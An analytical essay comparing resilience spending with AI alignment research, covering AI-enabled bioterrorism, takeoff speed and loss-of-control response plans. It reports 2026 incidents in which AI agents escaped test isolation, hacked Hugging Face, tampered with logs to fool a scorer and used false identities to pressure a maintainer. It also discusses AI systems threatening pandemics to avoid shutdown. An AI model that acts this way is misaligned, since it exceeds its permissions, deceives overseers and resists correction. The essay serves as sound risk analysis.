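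Asked why he doesn't work on AI, Snyder-Beattie said that working on biology could still do more good even if AI carries a 30% risk of extinction, because fewer than 100 people work full time on worst-case biological scenarios. About 600 work on technical AI safety. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of a field averts the same share of its risk. With a risk of 30% for AI and 1% to 3% for biology, one more person then does equal good in either field if that share is 1.7 to 5 times as large for biology as for AI. If doubling the AI field averts 3% of AI risk, doubling the biological field must avert 5% to 15% of biological risk, which is believable for someone who thinks an existing plan could halve that risk. If AI risk is 5.4%, the figure Denkenberger and colleagues use, biology doesn't need to be more tractable than AI unless its own risk is below about 0.9%.

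### Adding AI to the model

AI could help people who want to cause a pandemic, so newer models multiply the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic by the increase that AI brings, then take off what safeguards and defences remove:

yearly probability with AI = p × M × (1 − s)

Here p is the yearly probability without AI's help, M is the factor by which AI raises it, and s is the share that safeguards and defences remove. The resilience formula gives the existential risk removed per dollar when p × M × s replaces its yearly probability and share prevented, with the conversion factor L unchanged.

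The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives values for all but L. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 top forecasters, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and protected against misuse, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. So M is about 4.2 and s is 68%, and the safeguards remove almost nine tenths of the risk that AI adds.

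Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reaches similar numbers with a different method. He multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the shares who could make a virus, would try, would escape detection and would succeed in starting an epidemic. If AI lets another 10% of science and engineering graduates make influenza and also helps attackers plan, he estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% interval 0.15% to 13%). Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% without this AI help and 0.6% with it.

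Both models count epidemics far too small to threaten humanity. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, and his high estimate of 10 million is about 0.1% of the world's population. The additional risk comes to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. Safeguards that cost $1 billion a year and prevented most of these deaths would be an excellent use of public money.

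The cost of reducing existential risk with the same package depends on how often an epidemic leads to an existential catastrophe. In the forecasts, the safeguards lower the yearly probability of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. If one epidemic in 10,000 led to an existential catastrophe, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume for their laboratory pandemics, the package would remove 0.0085 basis points of existential risk a year, at about $118 billion per basis point. If one in 100 did, the price would be $1.2 billion. Governments have good reason to pay for the safeguards whatever they think about extinction, but a donor who cares only about existential risk should first ask whether the safeguards also lower the chance of the rare, far worse pandemic.

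### How much AI helps a novice

The forecasters gave their values of M as conditional predictions, and one of the conditions has already been met. The median expert expected the risk to reach 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts in which the median for 2028 was still 0.3%. They were mostly different people answering a slightly broader question, but a fivefold increase would probably still have been visible if they had taken the test result at face value.

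One reason for doubt is that answering questions about virology is easier than doing the laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human help on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

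Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction (the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

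Using 1.4 directly as M would be wrong because many human-caused epidemics would start with an accident or with trained people, and a novice who can make a virus still has to want to use it and avoid being caught. Parry and colleagues' respondents allowed for this. They put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, but at 0.7% if a later trial showed AI raising success from 5% to 25%. A fivefold gain in success therefore little more than doubled their estimate. If smaller gains follow the same pattern, a 1.4-fold gain would raise the risk by about a fifth. After seeing the actual result, respondents lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%.

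The trial predates the models of 2026. In OpenAI's own 2026 results, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, below the expert score of 54%, although leading models now far outperform expert virologists on the virology test. These are written tests, so they can't show whether a novice using the models would do better in the laboratory. Forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to find 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their record is little help in judging these forecasts, because forecasters have underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated laboratory success. Before the trial, the median forecast for the AI group was 27% success.

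The trial also measures novices, who may matter least for extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry about state weapons programmes and groups that want to kill everyone, and making a pathogen able to do that would presumably take a skilled team. AI might help such a team with design problems that beginners would never reach, and a trial with undergraduates does not measure the size of that effect. A model of existential risk therefore needs a separate M for experts, multiplied by a much smaller p and a much larger L.

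### Which budget gets the credit

Snyder-Beattie and Wiblin also discuss the possibility that a misaligned AI system could cause a pandemic itself. Disease can't harm an AI system, so the system could release a pathogen to weaken humanity, or threaten to release one to stop people from shutting it down. A modeller can count this as biological risk, because a pathogen causes the deaths, or as AI risk, because an AI system uses it.

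Suppose there is a 2% chance that people cause extinction with a pandemic and a 5% chance that misaligned AI causes extinction, including 1 percentage point by pandemic. The risk is then 3% in a biosecurity model that includes AI-caused pandemics and 5% in an AI model. Adding them gives 8%, but the true total is 7% because the sum counts AI-caused pandemics twice. If $10 billion of biodefence would stop half of all extinction-level pandemics, it would reduce extinction risk by 150 basis points at a cost of $67 million each. If the modeller counts AI-caused pandemics only as AI risk, the same spending gets credit for only 100 basis points and costs $100 million each, even though its actual effect is the same.

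Adding the benefits estimated by separate models causes a second error. If biodefence and alignment research would each halve the shared percentage point of risk, the sum implies that doing both would eliminate it. If their effects are independent, a quarter of a point would remain, because the second programme would halve only the half point left by the first.

The problem also affects ordinary misuse. AI companies pay for protections against misuse, often from AI safety budgets, but the forecasts above count the benefit as fewer epidemics. Researchers who survey people about "existential risk from AI" can't know whether respondents included terrorists using chatbots. Denkenberger and colleagues took their AI probabilities from such broad estimates, so the alignment half of their comparison may include some pandemics that alignment research would do little to prevent. A model that follows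 instructions perfectly could still help a terrorist cause one.

Respirators do nothing to improve an AI system's goals, but they could lower the chance that bad goals lead to catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie calls this deterrence by denial: if a pandemic would probably fail, a system has less reason to start one and a weaker threat to bargain with. How much this is worth depends mostly on what the system would do instead:

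risk removed = q × b × d × (1 − r)

If the probability of an AI existential catastrophe is 5.4%, 20% of such catastrophes would depend on a pandemic, and defences would stop or deter half of those pandemics, then biodefence removes 27 basis points of AI risk, assuming the AI system would have a 50% chance of succeeding by some other means. At a total cost of $10 billion, that is $370 million per basis point before counting any protection against human attackers. If the chance of succeeding by other means is 90%, the cost rises to $1.9 billion per basis point.

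Only the 5.4% has a source, but the formula shows which AI systems biodefence helps against. These systems need to kill or disable many people to take control, have no equally good alternative, and act after the equipment is in place. r is high for a system that could win by persuasion, cyberattack or quietly taking over important decisions, and for one so far beyond human ability that it could get round any defence. The value of biodefence against misaligned AI therefore depends on how quickly AI reaches that level.

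## How takeoff speed and AI capability change the answer

Like biodefence, resilient foods and backup for lost industry are useful only while people can still survive a disaster and rebuild, and a powerful enough AI system could make that impossible. The value of resilience spending therefore depends on which disasters happen before such a system exists, and on how powerful AI systems are when they first act against people.

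### Four kinds of danger

The food and industry models describe catastrophes unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption. Their assumptions about how well resilience spending works against these catastrophes hold until AI becomes transformative, meaning that it changes technology and the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Denkenberger and colleagues write that advanced AI would shorten the time for which resilient foods are useful, because it would either destroy humanity or bring far better technology for coping with failed harvests.

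Their model barely reflects this remark. Its two halves are independent, so an early arrival of AI in one doesn't shorten the protection in the other. The survey version's 20 years of protection come from the earlier paper on harvest shortfalls, and the expert version's 75 years come from the rate at which industry replaces its plants.

People can also cause disasters by misusing AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can do severe harm even when the AI has little autonomy, so this danger can arise before a takeoff. Examples include engineered pandemics and cyberattacks. The newsletter article *Part 2: The Intruder That Answers To No One* describes an FBI alert of November 2026 about hackers who use an open-source AI tool to automate break-ins. If such an attack cut off a country's electricity, shortwave radio and instructions for treating water would help as much as they would after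 a solar storm. A slow takeoff makes resilience more valuable because it prolongs the period in which human attackers have capable AI.

A third danger is a takeover attempt by an AI system with limited advantages. It might be better than any person at hacking but still need data centres, electricity and people to maintain them. Resilience can help people survive the damage and block some of the system's routes to power, such as starting a pandemic. It can also let people switch off the infrastructure the system depends on with less risk to themselves.

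These preparations may be worth almost nothing against a system with a decisive strategic advantage. Such a system could get around them, as it could with biodefence, and stored food would keep survivors alive only as long as the system allowed. A well-aligned system could presumably feed people after an eruption better than any plan written in the 2020s. In either case, the preparations would do most of their good before the system existed.

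### Planning for loss of control

Most work on AI risk is about preventing a loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) asks what people could do after one. He separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The first kind needs a response plan. Because no response can help with the second kind, people have to act beforehand to keep control from becoming impossible to regain.

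The response begins by cutting off what the system needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories or power. Gruetzemacher proposes three levels of severity. The mildest disrupts at most one data centre, while the next might shut down cloud regions or parts of the internet. The most severe shuts down power and production, and would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Responders would then have to remove the system before restoring anything, because it might have hidden dormant copies of itself on consumer devices.

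Resilient foods and backup for lost industry are also useful here because a government that can't feed its people without electricity will hesitate to turn it off. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know people could survive it. He thinks food is probably the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

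As an invented example, suppose a takeover would kill 8 billion people and a worldwide shutdown would kill 1 billion. Leaders who wanted to minimise expected deaths would order the shutdown once they thought a takeover was more than 12.5% likely. If preparations cut deaths from the shutdown to 200 million, the threshold would fall to 2.5%. At the lower threshold, leaders would order more shutdowns over false alarms, and each would still be a global catastrophe. How much the preparations help therefore depends on how well people can detect and verify a takeover attempt, a factor that Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out.

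Gruetzemacher also expects preparation to deter some AI systems, since a system considering a takeover would have to take the threat of a shutdown more seriously. Deterrence would work less well on a system that expected its developers to replace it soon. He notes that such a system might take large risks because it would gain nothing by waiting.

Gruetzemacher's framework also contains the main argument that resilience could still help against superintelligence, although many people assume that nobody could manage a loss of control to such a system. He argues that even a superintelligent system can't break physical or mathematical limits, and that engineers can build defences on those limits. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from equipment under human control, and power stations could have physical off switches that no cyberattack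 could bypass. A system might then have to rely on methods that often fail, such as persuading people. Spending on these defences wouldn't defeat a system that already had a decisive strategic advantage, but it might make that advantage harder to gain.

Even a small effect could be valuable. If there is a 5% chance that a system with a decisive strategic advantage takes over, and such measures turned one in ten of those takeovers into a contest that people won half the time, they would remove 25 basis points of existential risk. They would be cheaper than alignment research, at $58 million per basis point, if they cost less than about $1.5 billion.

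However, Gruetzemacher's examples depend on the assumption that systems which are secure today would also withstand a superintelligence, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. His approach also requires a complete list of the ways people could permanently lose control, because missing one might be enough for that to happen. He isn't sure which organisation could manage such a project, and many of the measures would do little unless most countries adopted them. His argument also mainly supports security engineering. Foods such as mushrooms and seaweed don't make it harder for an AI system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, except by making people more willing to order a shutdown.

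### The breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of real organisations. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it meant to keep isolated from the internet, but between 11 and 13 July they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also exposed some private data, but OpenAI said customer data and the service were unaffected.

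METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research. As *Part 2* recounts, the investigators found that 1,206 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents tampered with logs or disguised the commands they ran. The investigators concluded that these agents were trying to deceive the automated program scoring the test, not people.

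The UK's AI Security Institute also found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary products. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta reached the systems of outside organisations.

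*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes a "deviation", which causes some harm but falls short of what the US government treats as a national-level disaster, from "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. On the published facts, the 2026 breaches look like deviations.

They are good evidence that AI agents will cross limits and work together without being told to, which makes a takeover attempt by a limited system more plausible. They also show that humans can be slow to respond. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This delay supports Gruetzemacher's case for automatic circuit-breakers, which disconnect systems without waiting for a human decision.

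We can learn almost nothing from the breaches about a system with a decisive strategic advantage. A maintainer's refusal stopped one of these agents, but that is no reason to expect people to stop a system far beyond human ability. The breaches also don't show that such a system is coming. OpenAI says they happened because the agents were trying to solve the tests it had set them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a bounded loss of control, and backup for lost industry would be useful against it. This is one person's forecast, though, and the outages that hit several American companies in November 2026 don't confirm it, since IBTimes UK reports that investigators blamed ordinary technical problems.

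### Reversing the resilient-food result

The 20-fold advantage of the average dollar in the survey version of the resilient-food model assumes 20 years of protection and an AI existential risk of about 5.4%. If nothing else changes, the advantage is proportional to the years of protection and inversely proportional to the AI risk:

advantage = 20 × (T ÷ 20) × (5.4% ÷ q)

If AI makes the preparations useless after 5 years, the cost-effectiveness ratio of resilience to alignment research falls from 20 to 5. If only the AI risk changes, to 30%, the ratio falls to 3.6. With both changes it falls to 0.9, which makes alignment research slightly more cost-effective.

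The same changes reduce the advantage of the next dollar spent on resilient foods from a factor of 400 to 18, which is still a large lead. In the expert version, they reduce it from 100 to 1.2. This fall is proportionally larger because the expert version assumes that protection lasts longer, 75 years, so more of it is lost when AI cuts it short.

A result of 0.9 is effectively a tie, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse it again. The 0.9 depends on the assumption that doubling alignment work averts the same share of the bad scenarios at 30% risk as at 5.4%. If doubling instead cuts the odds of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, resilient foods stay ahead, at 1.2. The starting advantage is also uncertain. Multiplying the average inputs by hand gives about 110, which the two changes would reduce to 5.

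The years just before advanced AI could also be unusually dangerous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that during a rapid acceleration, small technical leads could turn into large differences in power between firms or countries. A country that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack first. If this made nuclear war four times as likely in each of the five years, protection during those years would be worth as much as 20 ordinary years of protection, and the advantage would return to 3.6.

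### The break-even probability

Nobody knows which kind of takeoff will happen, so a donor has to average over the possibilities. Let f be the probability of a fast takeoff. The expected value of a dollar of each kind is then:

resilience = f × R_fast + (1 − f) × R_slow

alignment research = f × A_fast + (1 − f) × A_slow

Each R adds up what resilience does against all four dangers in that kind of takeoff. R_fast is lower because there are fewer years in which to prevent ordinary disasters and misuse, and because an AI system is more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Setting the two sums equal gives the break-even probability:

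f* = (R_slow − A_slow) ÷ [(R_slow − A_slow) + (A_fast − R_fast)]

The formula applies only if resilience is more cost-effective in a slow takeoff and alignment research is more cost-effective in a fast one. If the same option is more cost-effective in both, there is no break-even probability.

The next table counts only the food catastrophes. In the slow case, resilient foods stay useful for 20 years and AI risk is 5.4%. In the fast case, they stay useful for 5 years and AI risk is 30%. "Fast" here means both soon and sudden, because the years of use depend on when the takeoff starts as well as on its speed. If a sudden takeoff started in 2045, resilient foods would still be useful for nearly 20 years.

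| Money for resilient foods | Advantage, slow takeoff | Advantage, fast takeoff | Break-even probability of fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, next dollar now | 400 | 18 | None (resilience always ahead) |
| Survey, average dollar | 20 | 0.9 | 97% |
| Survey, 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 0.3 | 55% |
| Survey, average dollar at ten times the cost | 2 | 0.09 | 17% |
| Expert, next dollar now | 27 | 1.2 | None (resilience always ahead) |
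| Expert, average dollar | 2.7 | 0.1 | 25% |

A donor would have to be about 97% sure of a fast takeoff to prefer alignment research, because resilient foods are only slightly worse in the fast case, where their advantage is 0.9, and much better in the slow one. For the 100 millionth dollar, their lead in the slow case is smaller, so a probability just above one half is enough.

A donor who is unsure about takeoff speed should average the value of a dollar spent on each cause across the scenarios, then compare the two averages. With a 50% chance of each takeoff, the average dollar in the survey version does 3.8 times as much good when spent on resilience as on alignment research. Averaging the two scenarios' ratios, 20 and 0.9, gives more than 10, because it ignores how much more a dollar of alignment research achieves when AI risk is high.

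### How takeoff speed changes alignment research

So far, the fast-takeoff case has changed only the size of the risk on the alignment side. A fast takeoff would probably also change how much alignment work gets done and how useful that work is.

In a slow takeoff, researchers can study AI systems that fail in limited ways and use what they learn on later, stronger ones. Governments can learn from these failures too. Three months after the Hugging Face breach, three American agencies published voluntary practices for what they call control incidents, in which highly capable agents break the limits set by their task or by human oversight without being told to. If AI had gone from human level to far beyond it in those three months, the guidance would have come too late. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden gains in capability leave less time to set up technical and social safeguards.

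A fast takeoff leaves only the work that people have done beforehand. This raises the value of an early dollar, because fewer later dollars will add to it. It also lowers it, because early researchers have to guess what the dangerous systems will be like. In the alignment formula, the effects combine as:

A_fast ÷ A_slow = (ratio of risks) × (ratio of shares averted by a doubling) ÷ (ratio of total spending)

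Each ratio is the fast value divided by the slow one. If the world spends $1 billion on alignment before a fast takeoff and $3 billion before a slow one, the next dollar is worth three times as much in the fast case as the table assumes. The break-even probability for the average dollar in the survey version then falls from 97% to 62%. But if early work is also much less useful, so that doubling it averts 0.3% of the bad scenarios instead of 3%, resilient foods are more cost-effective than alignment research in both cases, and there is no break-even probability.

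Expecting a fast takeoff therefore justifies choosing alignment research over resilience only if the donor also believes that research done now will apply to systems nobody has built yet. If it doesn't apply, a fast takeoff makes both options worse.

The two kinds of spending can also complement each other. Researchers can learn from a failed takeover attempt only if civilization survives it in good enough shape for them to continue their research.

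### How likely a fast takeoff is

A fast takeoff could come from feedback between AI systems and AI research. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback has to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. The product of three numbers must exceed 1: the return to research, the amount that better AI adds to research effort, and the amount that better algorithms add to AI's capabilities.

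Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores AI models on a common scale. They estimate the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the remaining number must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and the company's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Cunningham's team thinks the reported gain is very likely too high. On these figures, AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself.

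But 9% is an average, and they think the true figure is rising. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the rate over those 8 would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. If the real gain was only twofold and came in the same 8 points, the rate would be 9% again. Two of the people who wrote the paper say in a note published by METR (2026) that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

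People also might not see an acceleration coming. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how gains pass from one generation of AI to the next. In this model, AI progress can become self-amplifying before it visibly accelerates, and it can be rapid without being self-amplifying. The recent speed of progress is therefore weak evidence for or against self-amplification.

Sceptics expect the feedback to weaken. The blog post *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI will become central to AI research but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition. Cunningham and colleagues list possible bottlenecks in computing power and data, and note that local opposition has already stopped some data centres in the United States. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes a middle position,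 saying that fully autonomous self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Forecasts vary about as much as the arguments do. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In an older estimate, quoted in a comment on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the researcher Tom Davidson gave a median of 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them.

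Even a rapid acceleration might not give an AI system a decisive strategic advantage. Cunningham and colleagues expect any near-term acceleration to come mostly in areas where computers can easily check answers, such as software and mathematics. A system far ahead in software but much less capable in factories and politics would still depend on people. It would be dangerous, but closer to the limited systems that resilience can help against.

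None of these forecasts gives the probability of the fast case in the table, which also requires resilient foods to become useless within 5 years and AI risk to be 30%. In the survey version, resilient foods are far more cost-effective for the average dollar whether f is 8% or 60%. But for the 100 millionth dollar, or for a programme that costs ten times as much as planned, the break-even probability is between 8% and 60%, so two donors who disagree only about takeoff speed could reasonably choose differently.

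## How long the protection lasts

Resilience spending can stop being useful for reasons other than the arrival of powerful AI. Stored goods expire, equipment wears out, and governments forget plans that nobody rehearses. Alignment research doesn't wear out, and anyone can copy its results for free, but they may be useless if the AI systems that matter work differently from the ones researchers studied.

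Some resilience measures protect people for a long time. In their paper on loss of industry, Denkenberger and colleagues expect instructions for hand tools and animal-drawn carts to stay relevant because the tools aren't changing. Shortwave radios can work for decades, since their only important moving parts are cooling fans and the motors that turn the antennas. Plans are less durable because the officials who know them change jobs. A measure often lasts only as long as the part that fails first, such as the filters in stored respirators.

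### The effective lifetime

Suppose protection loses a share δ of its remaining strength each year, and there is also a yearly chance λ that some event, such as the arrival of transformative AI, makes the rest useless. After t years, the expected share still working is e^(−(δ + λ)t). Adding this up over all future years gives:

effective lifetime = 1 ÷ (δ + λ)

The result is in years of full-strength protection, so it can replace T in the resilience formula. With δ = 1/20 and no such event, the lifetime is 20 years. If λ is 1/10, the lifetime falls to 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10), or 6.7 years. This calculation assumes gradual decay. Protection that kept its full strength for 20 years and then vanished would have an effective lifetime of 8.6 years at the same λ.

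The next table applies the formula to the two versions of the resilient-food model, with their average inputs for full-scale nuclear war.

| Yearly chance of an event that ends usefulness | Survey: effective lifetime | Survey: cost per basis point | Expert: effective lifetime | Expert: cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | $530,000 | 75 years | $760,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 14 years | $740,000 | 30 years | $1.9 million |
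| 1 in 10 | 6.7 years | $1.6 million | 8.8 years | $6.5 million |
| 1 in 5 | 4 years | $2.6 million | 4.7 years | $12 million |

The gap between the two versions' lifetimes nearly disappears once λ reaches 1 in 10, so someone who expects transformative AI in about ten years has little reason to care whether a plan would otherwise have lasted 20 years or 75. All the prices stay well below the $58 million that the average inputs give for alignment research.

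The expert prices for short lifetimes are slightly too high. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the annual probability of war falls with each year of peace. It is about 0.7% in 2022 and averages 0.5% over the whole programme. A short-lived programme would cover only the early, more dangerous years, so at a λ of 1 in 10 a basis point would cost about $5 million instead of $6.5 million.

### Where the 20 and 75 years come from

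The survey version's range of 5 to 50 years derives from estimates by Denkenberger and Pearce, who gave planning and research separate lifetimes. They expected a plan to last from 3 years, about one presidential term, to 30 years, which requires more maintenance. They expected research and development to last 6 to 60 years. Their lognormal distributions have means of about 11 years for a plan and 22 for research, so a single figure of 20 years fits research much better than planning.

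How long the plan lasts matters because the research depends on it. Denkenberger and Pearce estimate the chance of feeding everyone in a 10% harvest shortfall at 1% to 10% with a plan alone, 3% to 30% with a plan and research, and 7% to 70% with a plan, research, and development outside the laboratory. If the plan lapses after 11 years, the laboratory results still exist, but governments are less likely to use them in time.

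The expert version's range of 30 to 150 years is based on how often industry replaces its plants, since a method for converting a pulp mill stays useful while similar mills exist. But the mill may outlast several generations of officials who were supposed to know about the method. For loss of industry, Sandberg's own inputs give a mean of only 20 years, based on a cautious estimate of how long the radios would last. It's hard to see why food plans should last nearly four times as long when both programmes depend on governments remembering what to do.

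None of these ranges comes from records of how long real emergency plans stayed usable. Such records would be especially helpful to people who expect advanced AI to arrive late, because the lifetime then depends mostly on δ.

### The missing cost of upkeep

Denkenberger and Pearce estimate that a plan costs $1 million to $30 million, with the high end paying for continuous briefing and updating. But their model draws cost and lifetime independently, so a run can combine a $1 million plan with a 30-year life. They call this conservative because it widens the range and makes the worst case worse. However, it also improves the best case, and it raises average cost-effectiveness if long-lived plans cost more.

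The later papers don't give upkeep a separate budget either. The resilient-food paper mentions that a smaller amount of money would maintain preparedness after the first few years. The industry paper suggests using some of the original budget to test and repair radios and to teach new officials the plans.

Denkenberger and Pearce's figures allow a rough estimate of the missing upkeep cost. Their average plan costs about $8 million and lasts 11 years. Replacing it once would extend its coverage to about 20 years and raise the survey version's price from $530,000 to about $580,000 per basis point. Covering the expert version's 75 years would take five or six replacements. These would cost about $45 million in total, more than the original programme's $40 million, and raise that version's price from $760,000 to about $1.6 million per basis point. Neither increase changes the ranking.

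Keeping up people's skills would cost far more. Training 3% of the world's population for five hours a year would cost about $10 billion annually, at $10 per hour of training. Denkenberger and Pearce calculate the cost of training over ten years and estimate that it would raise the chance of feeding everyone only from 7–70% to 9–90%. The cheaper programme would leave most of the teaching until after the disaster, when the media could distribute audio and video lessons.

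### Research that goes out of date

The alignment half of the model has no term for decay. One of its methods counts AI risk over the next 100 years, so research done now gets the same credit for preventing a catastrophe in 2100 as for preventing one in 2030. Denkenberger and colleagues think that counting a longer period for AI than for resilient foods probably makes the foods look worse than they should.

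Decay affects the two kinds of spending differently. Resilient foods provide some protection every year, while alignment research has to work when dangerous systems arrive. If research goes out of date at a yearly rate δ and those systems have a yearly chance λ of arriving, then on average:

share of research still useful = λ ÷ (δ + λ)

If δ is 1/5 and λ is 1/10, a third of the research is still useful when it is needed, and the cost rises from $58 million to $174 million per basis point. If λ is 1/50, one eleventh is still useful and the cost is about $640 million. An early arrival of AI therefore shortens the life of resilience spending but gives alignment research less time to become obsolete. The formula doesn't account for the fact that an early arrival also leaves less time to do the research.

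The decay rate of 1/5 is invented, and a single rate is too simple. A technique that depends on the internal design of today's models could lose its value as soon as developers change that design, but a good test of whether a system is deceiving its overseers might still work. Obsolete projects also leave behind trained researchers and knowledge of what failed. If half the value of present research never decays and the other half decays at 1/5, two thirds of the total value remains at a λ of 1/10, and a basis point costs $87 million.

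### A recurring risk and a one-time transition

A nuclear war could happen in any year, so a food plan that lapses in 2046 gives no protection in 2047. Having to renew the plan isn't in itself a reason to reject it, because repeating an $80 million programme every 20 years would cost $400 million over a century and remove about five times as much risk, so the cost per basis point of risk removed would hardly change. Later rounds might be cheaper because nobody would have to invent the foods again.

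The transition to AI far beyond human ability might happen only once. If the resulting systems pursue the goals people intended, they could help keep later systems safe, and the success might be permanent. The formula already includes preventing a total and permanent loss in the benefit of alignment research, so this possible permanence doesn't justify multiplying that benefit again.

There may also be no single transition, because developers keep releasing new generations of AI and each could fail in a new way. Suppose the 5.4% risk is spread evenly over ten generations. A method that works only on the first two can affect only about a fifth of the total risk, which raises the cost to about $290 million per basis point. Alignment methods would then have to be renewed repeatedly too.

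### When later risk stays high

Even a permanent success is worth little if another danger soon destroys humanity. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries. Removing all the risk from the first century raises that chance only to 13%.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses this point to challenge the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then:

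V = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, regardless of the level of risk. Even eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth only one extra century. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because the higher risk leaves more to remove but also makes the expected future shorter, and the two effects cancel.

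Optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half of the present century's value. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value. If value does not grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five ninths of the present century's value.

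The main reply is that the present may be an unusually dangerous period. Thorstad gives the example of someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but will live a long life if they survive it. They should spend a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same danger lasted a year, they would almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

His model of a dangerous period works the same way. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, only about 0.1 centuries. The reply therefore holds only if risk falls soon and very far.

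Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. Humanity might become wiser, but he finds accounts of how this would happen too vague. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety until risk approaches zero, but Thorstad objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst threats come from new technology. He also argues that settling other planets would protect people from asteroids better than from engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

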